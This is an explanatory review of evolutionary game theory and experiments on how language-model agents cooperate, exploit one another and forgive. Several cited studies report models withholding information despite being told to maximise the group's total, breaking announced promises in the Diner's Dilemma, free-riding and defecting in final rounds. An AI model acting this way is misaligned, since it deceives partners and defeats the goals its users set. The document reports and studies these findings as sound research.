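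García and van Veelen conclude that smarter strategies wouldn't stop the cycles. Their theory covers every deterministic rule, including rules that no computer could run. They think it matters more which new strategies appear, and how often. For AI agents, that would mean that which variants developers and users create, and how often, matters more than how capable any one model is. Still, the simulated agents never made mistakes, and mistakes can make some strategies stable, so the cycles may be less inevitable in practice than in this model.

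### Beating every partner

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered rules that hardly anyone had expected to exist. A player who remembers only the last round can fix a relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the partner does. The rules are called zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. The most worrying ones are extortion strategies. If s is the extortioner's average score per round in a very long game and p is the partner's, an extortion strategy guarantees that

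s − 1 = χ(p − 1).

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner's payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff by three times as much as its partner's does. Tit for Tat is the fair case, with χ = 1.

In Press and Dyson's example with χ = 3, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and the partner defected, 7/26 after it defected and the partner cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Against a partner that always cooperates, it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The partner then earns 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 per round, and the extortioner earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73.

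| Partner's behaviour | Partner earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperates | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The partner does best by cooperating every time, although this helps the extortioner even more. Press and Dyson tested a partner that improved its own score in small steps against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points per round, while the extortioner scored 3.94. A partner that understands it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both, and hope that the extortioner will offer better terms. An AI agent that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score could be easy to extort.

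### Why extortioners spread poorly

A strategy that wins every match can still fail to take over a population, because it meets its own kind more often as it spreads. When two extortioners meet, they sooner or later defect in the same round. Neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, so from then on both earn 1 point per round.

An extortioner with χ = 3 keeps its own gain above a payoff of 1 three times as large as its opponent's. In a population of unconditional cooperators, a rare extortioner earns 3.73 while the residents earn 3, so extortion spreads at first. But among extortioners, an unconditional cooperator earns 1.91 and an extortioner only 1, so the two types balance when extortioners make up 4/9 of the population. Extortioners can't invade a population of Tit for Tat players. Tit for Tat keeps the two players' scores equal, and one gain can be three times an equal gain only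 if both are zero, so a rare extortioner earns 1 while the residents earn 3 from each other.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) test a related zero-determinant strategy that holds any partner's score at 2. Its opponent is Pavlov, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. The zero-determinant strategy wins the match by 2.45 to 2, but Pavlov players earn 3 from each other, while zero-determinant players earn only 2 from each other. Pavlov drove the zero-determinant players to extinction from every starting mixture, even when they made up 90% of the population at the start.

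Zero-determinant players can do better if they recognise each other. Adami and Hintze considered players of this kind that identify each other by a tag and cooperate among themselves. With the same payoffs, they still can't invade Pavlov one at a time, but they would spread if they started above about 35% of the population. Agents from one developer might be able to recognise each other similarly. The advantage may not last, because rivals can copy the tag or learn to recognise their own kind.

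Extortion also does better in very small populations, where beating one rival matters more. Suppose one extortioner with χ = 3 joins a group of Pavlov players. It earns 2.36 from each of them, and each earns 1.45 from it. If this makes a group of three, each Pavlov player has one Pavlov partner and averages 2.23, less than the extortioner, but in a group of four it has two Pavlov partners and averages 2.48, more than the extortioner. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) simulated populations whose members could use any strategy with a one-round memory in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten.

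In larger populations, extortioners can even help cooperation start. Hilbe and colleagues showed that extortioners tie with constant defectors, so they can drift into a population of defectors, and Pavlov players can then replace the extortioners. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014), which studies agents that play only with their neighbours, compares extortioners to a Trojan horse.

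The more serious exception is when there are two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, so extortioners on one side never have to deal with each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that neither side could extort the other if both adapted at the same speed. If one side adapted more slowly, it came to use extortion, and in one simulation it took over 90% of the gains from cooperation. The faster side kept adjusting to the slower side's behavior, which led it to cooperate on bad terms. Many AI markets could have this structure, for example if a platform rarely changes its agents' rules while its customers' agents constantly adapt to them.

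### Losing every match and staying

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found zero-determinant strategies that do well in populations for the opposite reason. These generous strategies never outscore their partners. In the game they simulated, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3, so mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each. A generous strategy guarantees that

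2 − p = χ(2 − s),

where s is now the generous player's score and χ lies between 0 and 1. If cooperation breaks down, both fall short of 2, but the generous player falls further short.

When χ = 2/3, a generous player still cooperates in 2 rounds out of 11 with a partner that always defects. The defector earns 0.55 per round and the generous player loses 0.18. The defector wins the match, but it can't spread among generous players because they earn 2 per round from each other.

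A strategy can be too generous to resist invasion. Stewart and Plotkin call a resident strategy robust if no single newcomer takes over more often than it would by chance. When selection is weak, a generous zero-determinant strategy in a population of N agents is robust only if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), where χ is the loss to a partner that causes a breakdown in cooperation, divided by the generous player's loss. This minimum is 0.57 for twelve agents and close to one half for large populations.

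In simulations of 100 agents restricted to zero-determinant strategies, populations that began with extortion evolved towards generosity. When any strategy with a one-round memory could appear, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than they would have by chance, except when they were very small. Hilbe and colleagues had found that strategies close to Pavlov did best in larger populations. Stewart and Plotkin also found that selection strongly favoured these strategies, but they identified a strategy that can replace Pavlov. Even a robust generous strategy can be replaced by a type that only ties with it, so indirect invasion remains possible.

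### What "stable" can mean

Every strategy can eventually be displaced, so it is more useful to compare how much of the population each one needs to persist. Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, used this comparison to defend part of Axelrod's view. They proved that cooperative strategies that retaliate need the smallest share of the population to stabilise. Less efficient strategies need more, and pure defection is the least robust.

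In the two indirect invasions, Tit for Tat can resist invasion with a smaller share of the population than constant defectors need. At w = 0.9, Tit for Tat keeps defectors at a disadvantage as long as it makes up more than about 56% of the population and everyone else cooperates unconditionally. Constant defectors need about 90% to keep out the agents that open with two cooperative moves, if everyone else plays Suspicious Tit for Tat. At w = 0.99, the thresholds are 51% for Tit for Tat and 99% for constant defectors.

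Stability can also mean that cooperation lasts a long time and returns soon after it collapses. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* models finite populations with only three strategies and finds that the populations cycle from constant defection to Tit for Tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Suppose a Moran process has 100 agents and w = 0.9, and newcomers are equally likely to be either of the other two types and arrive so rarely that each spreads or dies out before the next arrives. The population then spends about 80% of its time playing Tit for Tat, 19% defecting and 2% cooperating unconditionally. At w = 0.6, it defects practically all the time, because Tit for Tat almost never spreads from a single player through a population of defectors.

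Recovery also depends on population size. In the population of 100 at w = 0.9, it takes about 100 unconditionally cooperative newcomers, on average, before one takes over and lets defectors in, but only about 24 Tit for Tat newcomers to restore cooperation afterwards. With 1,000 agents, those numbers rise to about 1,000 and 1,400, and the population spends only about 40% of its time playing Tit for Tat. But newcomers can arrive together. If an operator replaced 100 of 1,000 defectors with Tit for Tat players at once, the Tit for Tat players would be above the 6% invasion threshold and would earn more than the defectors from the start.

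## What do weaker models do to cooperation, and do stronger ones do better?

So far, nearly every agent has carried out its rule perfectly, but real agents make mistakes.

Suppose each intended move has a small chance of flipping to its opposite. Two Tit for Tat players cooperate until one defects by mistake, and then they take turns defecting. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or leave both defecting. A mistake during mutual defection starts the alternation again.

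In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes. Copying only swaps the two players' moves, and errors shift the pair between outcomes symmetrically. If all four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are therefore equally likely in the next, and the pair approaches this even split from any start. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round instead of 3, however small ε is. The error rate only determines how long the decline takes. The expected payoff in round t is

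2.25 + (1 − 2ε)^t − 0.25(1 − 2ε)^(2t).

With 1% errors, two Tit for Tat players each average 2.99 points in the first round, 2.90 in the tenth and 2.38 in the hundredth. At w = 0.9, where partners meet ten times on average, each still collects 29.0 points instead of 30. Long partnerships protect reciprocators from defectors, but errors lower payoffs more as a partnership goes on.

Constant defectors gain little from errors directly. At w = 0.9 with 1% errors, a lone defector collects 14.6 points from each Tit for Tat player, about half of what Tit for Tat players earn from each other. Unconditional cooperators do gain, collecting 29.6 points, because they never retaliate and so never start a feud. Without errors, they only tie with Tit for Tat and have to spread by luck, but with errors, selection favours them. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, they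 easily replace Tit for Tat, and defectors can then invade.

A single newcomer that plays Tit for Tat but errs 10% of the time doesn't spread among residents who err 1% of the time, because it gets 26.8 points from each resident, while residents get 29.0 from each other. Each resident gets only 25.6 from dealing with the newcomer. If one partner in ten erred this often, a resident's average would fall slightly, from 29.0 to 28.7.

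### Forgiveness and its price

The standard remedy is Generous Tit for Tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. One act of forgiveness is enough to end a feud. With q = 1/3 and a 1% error rate, two generous players average 2.97 points per round in a very long game, compared with 2.25 for two strict Tit for Tat players.

The right amount of forgiveness depends on the payoffs. A partner that deliberately defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and if it does, the cheat loses 3 points. On average, the cheat gains more than it loses if 3(1 − q) is less than 2, or q is above 1/3. A constant defector would get 1 + 4q points per round and needs q above 1/2 to beat the residents, so the occasional cheat sets the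 tighter limit. These limits assume that partners are almost certain to meet again. At w = 0.9 there may be no next round in which to retaliate, and the tighter limit falls to about 26%.

Even below the limit, forgiveness helps defectors. If there are no errors and the residents forgive a quarter of defections at w = 0.9, a lone constant defector collects 23 points from each of them, compared with 14 from a strict Tit for Tat player. It still can't invade, because the residents earn 30 from each other. But defectors take over if they start above about 68% of the population, compared with 94% when the residents play strict Tit for Tat.

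Generous players are therefore bad at getting cooperation started. Discover's account of work by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund described how nice strategies depend on less nice ones that later disappear. Tit for Tat fits that role well because it can spread from a small share of the population, then loses out to more forgiving strategies once errors are the main problem.

The best level of forgiveness also depends on how many partners an agent has. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* calculated how generous residents can be before a single agent that always defects earns more than they do. This limit fell as agents had more partners and as their experience with one partner had more effect on how they treated another.

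Some rules forgive in a fixed pattern instead of at random. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* makes the case for Tit for Two Tats, which always ignores an isolated error. But it retaliates only after two defections in a row, so an exploiter can defect every other round without being punished and average 4 points per round, more than any honest agent earns.

### Win-Stay, Lose-Shift

Pavlov is also called Win-Stay, Lose-Shift because it repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and otherwise switches. It repairs errors without randomness. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

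Win-Stay, Lose-Shift also has an advantage that Generous Tit for Tat lacks. If it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps defecting and earns 5 each round. This stops unconditional cooperators from building up in a population of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players, where they would make it easier for defectors to invade.

With the usual payoffs, a constant defector earns exactly as much against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift as the rule earns against itself. The rule alternates between cooperating and defecting against a constant defector, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn. That makes 6 every two rounds, the same as two rounds of mutual cooperation at 3 each. Errors give the defector a slight advantage. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* that with 0.1% errors, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift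 earns 2.995 per round against itself, while a constant defector earns 2.999 against it.

Any chance that the partnership will end favors the defector further, because it gets its 5 points first. At w = 0.9 and without errors, the defector collects 31.05 points to the residents' 30, and defectors do better in every mixture of the two types. If residents return to cooperation after mutual defection only two thirds of the time, the defector's total falls to 27.5, below the residents' 30. Unakafov and colleagues count this strategy as a form of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift too, but it recovers from mistakes more slowly.

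*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift also stops correcting errors when players take turns instead of moving at once. AI agents that negotiate or exchange messages usually take turns. In one example, two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players earned 56% as much as two unconditional cooperators, and two Tit for Tat players earned 55%. Two players using Forgiver, which answers a defection with one defection and then tries to cooperate again, earned 92%. A lone player that always defected still could not spread among Forgiver players, because it earned less from them than they earned from each other.

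### How forgiving are language models?

Language models seem to forgive much less than this theory recommends, which is to cooperate after about a third of an opponent's defections in a long partnership with rare errors. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Gemini 3 Flash's figures were 83.6% and 0.3%.

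If two agents followed Claude's two percentages exactly, they would cooperate only about 38% of the time in a very long game. That probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the defections came from opponents programmed to behave badly, and refusing to forgive a constant defector is sensible. The figures don't show how a model would treat an otherwise cooperative partner that defected once.

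Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), got reciprocity backwards. It cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent defected. Affonso points out that any opponent could exploit this by learning to defect.

Yet the same model cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), which varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, cooperated in about 99.9% of moves when it saw no history and in every move when it saw any. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round, but 25% when it could see eighty. So weaker models don't all behave alike, and a change of prompt or set-up can make the same model look very cooperative or uncooperative. Full cooperation among copies of a model also doesn't show whether they would retaliate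 against a defector.

### Small models at a shared lake

Weak agents can also fail by misjudging how much harvesting a shared resource can sustain. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) put ten copies of one model in a simulated fishing village. Each agent chose how hard to fish, on a scale from 0 to 1. It had to eat a fixed amount each round and starved if its savings ran out. Agents could see each other's effort and earnings, could pay to punish someone, and voted each round on a village policy. They were not told how effort turned into fish or how fast the fish grew back.

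The lake held up to 300 fish. It could sustain a catch of up to about 45 fish a round in the rich setting and about 15 in the harsh one. Gupta and colleagues gave each agent a selfish starting attitude or an altruistic one, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and compared villages of altruists, villages of selfish agents and mixed villages. They ran each combination ten times for up to 50 rounds. A run ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved.

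In the harsh setting, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started out altruistic. The smaller models, which included one as large as Llama 3.3 70B, overfished early and soon collapsed, whatever attitude they started with. Starting out altruistic apparently wasn't enough for a model that couldn't work out how much fishing the lake could sustain.

The statistical support for this is modest. The choice of model for the village accounted for about 6% of the variation in survival time, and differences in how the models responded to starting attitudes accounted for another 11%. When Gupta and colleagues compared the models in pairs, only the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B was clearly larger than chance would explain.

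Larger models didn't always succeed in the rich setting either. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, but villages of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled on cautious fishing policies, kept to them, and typically ended after about 30 rounds. Some of the smaller models did better there with selfish starting attitudes, because the altruists sometimes caught too little and starved. An agent can wreck cooperation by holding back too much, a possibility the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out.

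### Does reasoning make models cooperate?

The first experiments suggested that better reasoning makes these problems worse. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game. Four players each choose whether to keep 100 points or put them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A contribution of 100 returns only 50 to the contributor, but if everyone contributes, everyone ends with 200.

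GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out fifteen steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33%. They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering:

| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
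| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | the same with extended thinking | 93% |

These were single-round games, where a player earns more by keeping its points whatever the others do. The drop in cooperation may therefore mean only that the models calculated better while assuming they should maximize their own points. Claude's small drop suggests that reasoning doesn't have to lead a model to keep its points.

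Repetition should make cooperation more attractive. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game over 15 rounds. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens per round and chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. Agents that contributed five tokens or fewer counted as free-riders.

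Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, and neither did GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and free-rode 69% of the time, and its explanations described free-riding as the best strategy for personal gain. But more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini free-rode 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at the medium setting and 30% at the high one. o1-preview free-rode 51% of the time, but that figure and the one for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run.

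*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) weakens the general claim. The study tested 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on six group games. It scored behaviour from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome when everyone follows narrow self-interest. Reasoning versions scored about 0.02 worse, but the uncertainty range ran from 0.07 better to 0.11 worse, so the data are consistent with a slight benefit, no effect or a moderate harm. Larger models cooperated slightly more, with a tenfold increase in size improving the score by 0.05 to 0.06. Play was close to the group's best outcome in only 2.4% of cases in the public goods game and 0.5% in the shared-resource game.

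In Affonso's results, bigger models also seem to cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 6% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated about 70% of the time and its cheaper Haiku models about 40%. Different opponents could explain part of the gap, because the frontier models named here played only fixed strategies, while most of the cheaper models also played each other. A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, but the rate can also change between one developer's releases. Google's Flash models went from 8% to 57% over successive releases.

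*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that agents which infer their partners' strategies and weigh future rounds will eventually settle into a Nash equilibrium. Agents that consider only the current round should generally fail to sustain cooperation, which fits the one-round results well. Reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, because permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

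### When helping costs nothing

In a social dilemma, it is hard to tell whether an agent fails to cooperate because it can't or because it won't. To find out, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the dilemma. They gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information, which the copies had to request from each other to finish tasks. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and the researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

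OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, and the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, general ability hardly predicted performance. Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, reaching 26% when it made the requests and 86% when it answered them. GPT-4.1 mini did badly at both.

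Yadav and colleagues conclude that models such as o3 withhold information, and the agents' private notes did contain explicit decisions to do so. The test in which software makes the requests may overstate withholding for some models. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests truthfully, but it achieved only 17% of the best result when software made the requests, perhaps because it couldn't handle so many at once. Still, withholding and lack of competence responded to different remedies. Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information.

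### Strong models against weak ones

None of this shows a strong model taking advantage of a weak one, because most of these experiments had copies of the same model interact. Few studies have yet tested for it directly in repeated games.

Li and Shirado had groups of four agents play ten rounds of their public goods game, with 100 groups for each possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. They didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions.

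In the opening round, GPT-4o contributed about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. At those rates, a lone o1 agent grouped with three GPT-4o agents would average about 233 points, and each GPT-4o agent about 158. With two of each, the o1 agents would average 195 and the GPT-4o agents 120. GPT-4o agents in a group of their own would also average 195, so two o1 agents still beat their partners but already do no better than cooperators in a group without free-riders.

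Outcomes worsened for everyone in later rounds. GPT-4o contributed less in response to o1's free-riding, and although o1 contributed somewhat more, the groups with two of each still ended below 50% cooperation. So o1 fits the description of an invader that lowers the average as it spreads. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) similarly reports that stronger models can worsen collective outcomes when resources are scarce.

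Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, found a much larger gap between models from different developers. In their game, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Each earns 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. The expensive meal is worth 5 points more to the person who eats it and adds 6 to the bill, or 1.2 per diner, so each diner always earns more by ordering it. The agents announced their orders before choosing but were free to change them. Each group played ten rounds, and Shi and colleagues ran every combination twenty times.

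| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent earned | Each of the others earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

These payoffs are consistent with GPT-5.2 and Claude ordering the expensive meal almost every time, and Llama ordering the cheap one in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and about half with Claude. Llama apparently relied on the others' promises to order the cheap meal. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Having Llama announce last, after receiving the others' announcements, increased its losses.

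Five Llama agents playing together chose the cheap order almost every time and earned 2.99 each, compared with 2.00 for five GPT-5.2 agents. But one Claude agent grouped with four Llama agents earned 5.99, close to the maximum of 6.8. If users switched to whichever model earned more, Claude would spread through a population of Llama agents, and the average payoff would probably fall towards 2.

Exploiting Llama took no special cunning, since a program that always ordered the expensive meal would have done it just as well. Llama could have earned 2 by ordering it too, so the strong agent's exploitation depended on Llama's mistake. The models differed in developer and training as well as ability, so the experiment can't isolate ability as the cause. The effect also depended heavily on the game. Payoff gaps reached at most 0.45 in a public goods game and were smaller in most of the others.

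Capable models can also exploit knowing when a game will end. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Defecting only in the last round harms a partner far less than free-riding for all ten.

Exploitation by stronger agents is better documented than damage by weaker ones, though only in a handful of games. Two studies, one by Li and Shirado and one by Shi and colleagues, mixed different models and measured which ones lost. The evidence on weak models comes from societies made up entirely of them, and it shows that they can ruin a resource they depend on. There is little direct evidence on how much damage a few weak models would do to a group of competent cooperators, but theory predicts a small loss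 if the group forgives occasional mistakes.

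## Which agents survive when models from rival developers compete?

Axelrod's computer tournaments are the template for experiments in which different kinds of agents compete. In the first, fourteen programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, and Tit for Tat won. The second attracted 62 entries. Axelrod had given every entrant an analysis of the first tournament's results, and Tit for Tat won again.

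The entrants had drawn opposite lessons from the analysis. Some decided that more forgiving programs would score better, and one of them entered Tit for Two Tats. Others wrote programs to exploit forgiving ones. One of these, Tester, defected in the first round to test whether its opponent would retaliate. If the opponent ever did, Tester went back to cooperating and played Tit for Tat from then on. Otherwise it soon began to defect every other round. Tit for Two Tats never retaliated against this and finished only 24th. But Tester finished 46th, because its probing lost it points against programs that did retaliate.

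A tournament score counts every opponent equally, including programs so weak that nobody would enter them again. Axelrod therefore also simulated many generations of the second tournament. Harrington, which had finished eighth, spread at first but died out once the programs it exploited had disappeared.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which also checks every 25 rounds whether its opponent is worth cooperating with, won 31%. Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner. The field also suited Tit for Tat, since programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to get along with it. With a 1% error rate,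 Tit for Tat lost its lead.

Knight and colleagues then added 209 other strategies. Strategies that computers had optimised by trial and error took eleven of the top sixteen places. They mostly cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. But these rankings come from tournament scores alone, so some of the new leaders might decline, as Harrington did, if weak strategies died out.

### Gemini and GPT among the classic strategies

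Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran the first evolutionary tournaments to mix models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with classic strategies. Most of the tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. The classic strategies included Tit for Tat, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, an agent that moved at random, and Bayesian, a program that estimates which strategy its opponent is using and plays the best response. In each of a tournament's five phases, every agent played every other agent once, making 276 matches per phase, and successful types then gained copies.

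The models received the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after each round. They made about 32,000 moves across seven tournaments and wrote a short explanation before each one. The table shows the three standard tournaments with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger of the two pairs tested.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | GPT cooperated | Gemini agents at the end | GPT agents at the end |
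|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, partners play only 1.33 rounds on average. The 25% chance of another round is well below the 50% that Tit for Tat needs to hold off defectors, so theory predicts that a constant defector will spread from any starting share. Gemini behaved almost exactly like a constant defector and grew from 2 agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. The other 8 survivors played Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens by defecting, and most of their matches ended before a second move.

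The invasion left only Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defected on nearly every move and earned about 1 point per round. The cooperative agents they replaced would have earned 3 points per round from each other.

A simple program that always defects would have done about as well, so the result doesn't show that Gemini had unusual strategic skill. More importantly, Gemini cooperated 85% of the time when matches were long, so a developer that tested it only in long matches would have had no warning of how it would behave in short ones. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, cooperated slightly more as matches got shorter.

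The models' explanations suggest why. In a sample from the 75% tournament, almost all of Gemini's explanations mentioned how long the match might last, compared with three of GPT-4o mini's ten. In one of the rare cases where Gemini cooperated, it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue from examples like this that the written reasoning drives the choice. The mistake fits that view but is only one example.

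In the long matches, the language models survived but did not do especially well. When the ending chance was 10%, Bayesian grew from 2 agents to 7. In another tournament with the same ending chance, the researchers put a random agent back into the population after every phase. Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat finished with 4 agents each, Gemini with 3 and GPT-4o mini with 2.

### How the selection rule shaped the results

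A type's number of agents in the next phase depended on its average score per move, F, and on the average of all the types' scores, F̄:

new number = old number × (F/F̄)², rounded to the nearest whole agent.

A type with two agents therefore stays at two if it scores between about 87% and 112% of the average. In the tournament with a 25% ending chance, no type gained or lost an agent in five phases. Rounding alone would produce this result as long as every type stayed within that range, though Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret it as an equilibrium between the incentives to cooperate and to exploit.

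The rule also makes extinction abrupt. If rounding produces too many agents, the simulation removes the surplus from the lowest-scoring type first, moving to the next lowest only once that type is gone. This probably explains why Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat and GPT-4o mini all fell from two agents to none between the second and third phases of the 75% tournament. With a gentler rule, GPT-4o mini would presumably still have declined, but more slowly.

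Each tournament ran only once, so a difference such as 3 agents against 2 means little. The takeover in the shortest matches is more convincing because it was so large and theory predicts it. All the models are now old.

### Would a constant defector have spread?

The last tournament included models from all three developers, with a 10% ending chance. It started with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Bayesian agent and the random agent. The random agent died out. The Bayesian agent and Gemini finished with 6 copies each, Claude with 5 and GPT-4o mini with 3. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves, but they responded very differently to being exploited.

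None of the seven tournaments included an agent that always defects. We can estimate how one would have done from how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time after its partner had exploited it and 40% of the time after both had defected. If it followed these percentages exactly against a constant defector, its long-run cooperation rate x would satisfy

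x = 0.63x + 0.40(1 − x),

which gives about 51%. The defector would then earn 1 + 4x, or about 3.06 points per round. Two copies of Claude would earn only about 2.95 from each other, because they would sometimes defect without provocation.

| Model | Cooperated after being exploited | A constant defector would earn from it | Two copies would earn from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 3.06 | 2.95 |
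| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 1.94 | 2.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 1.57 | 2.30 |

On these figures, a constant defector could invade a population of Claude 3 Haiku agents but not one of either other model. Gemini is the safest against defectors, but the drawback is that two copies of Gemini rarely recover from a stray defection.

These estimates are rough because the percentages average over very different opponents, including the random agent. After twenty defections in a row, a model would probably forgive less often than its average. Still, Claude finished with more agents than GPT-4o mini even though it was apparently easier to exploit. Doing well among mostly cooperative agents doesn't show that a model can resist a determined exploiter.

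### Populations of written strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies in advance instead of choosing move by move. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into computer code. This lets a user inspect a strategy before deploying it.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. They did this with three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt described the game directly. The scenario prompt disguised it as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. The refinement prompt asked the model to criticise and rewrite the strategy it had written from the plain prompt. The neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones, usually cooperating first and then playing something close to Tit for Tat.

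Willis and colleagues put twelve agents in a Moran process. Each agent had a fixed attitude and drew a random strategy with that attitude for each 1,000-round match. The process ran until all twelve agents had the same attitude. When it started with four agents of each attitude, the aggressive ones took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

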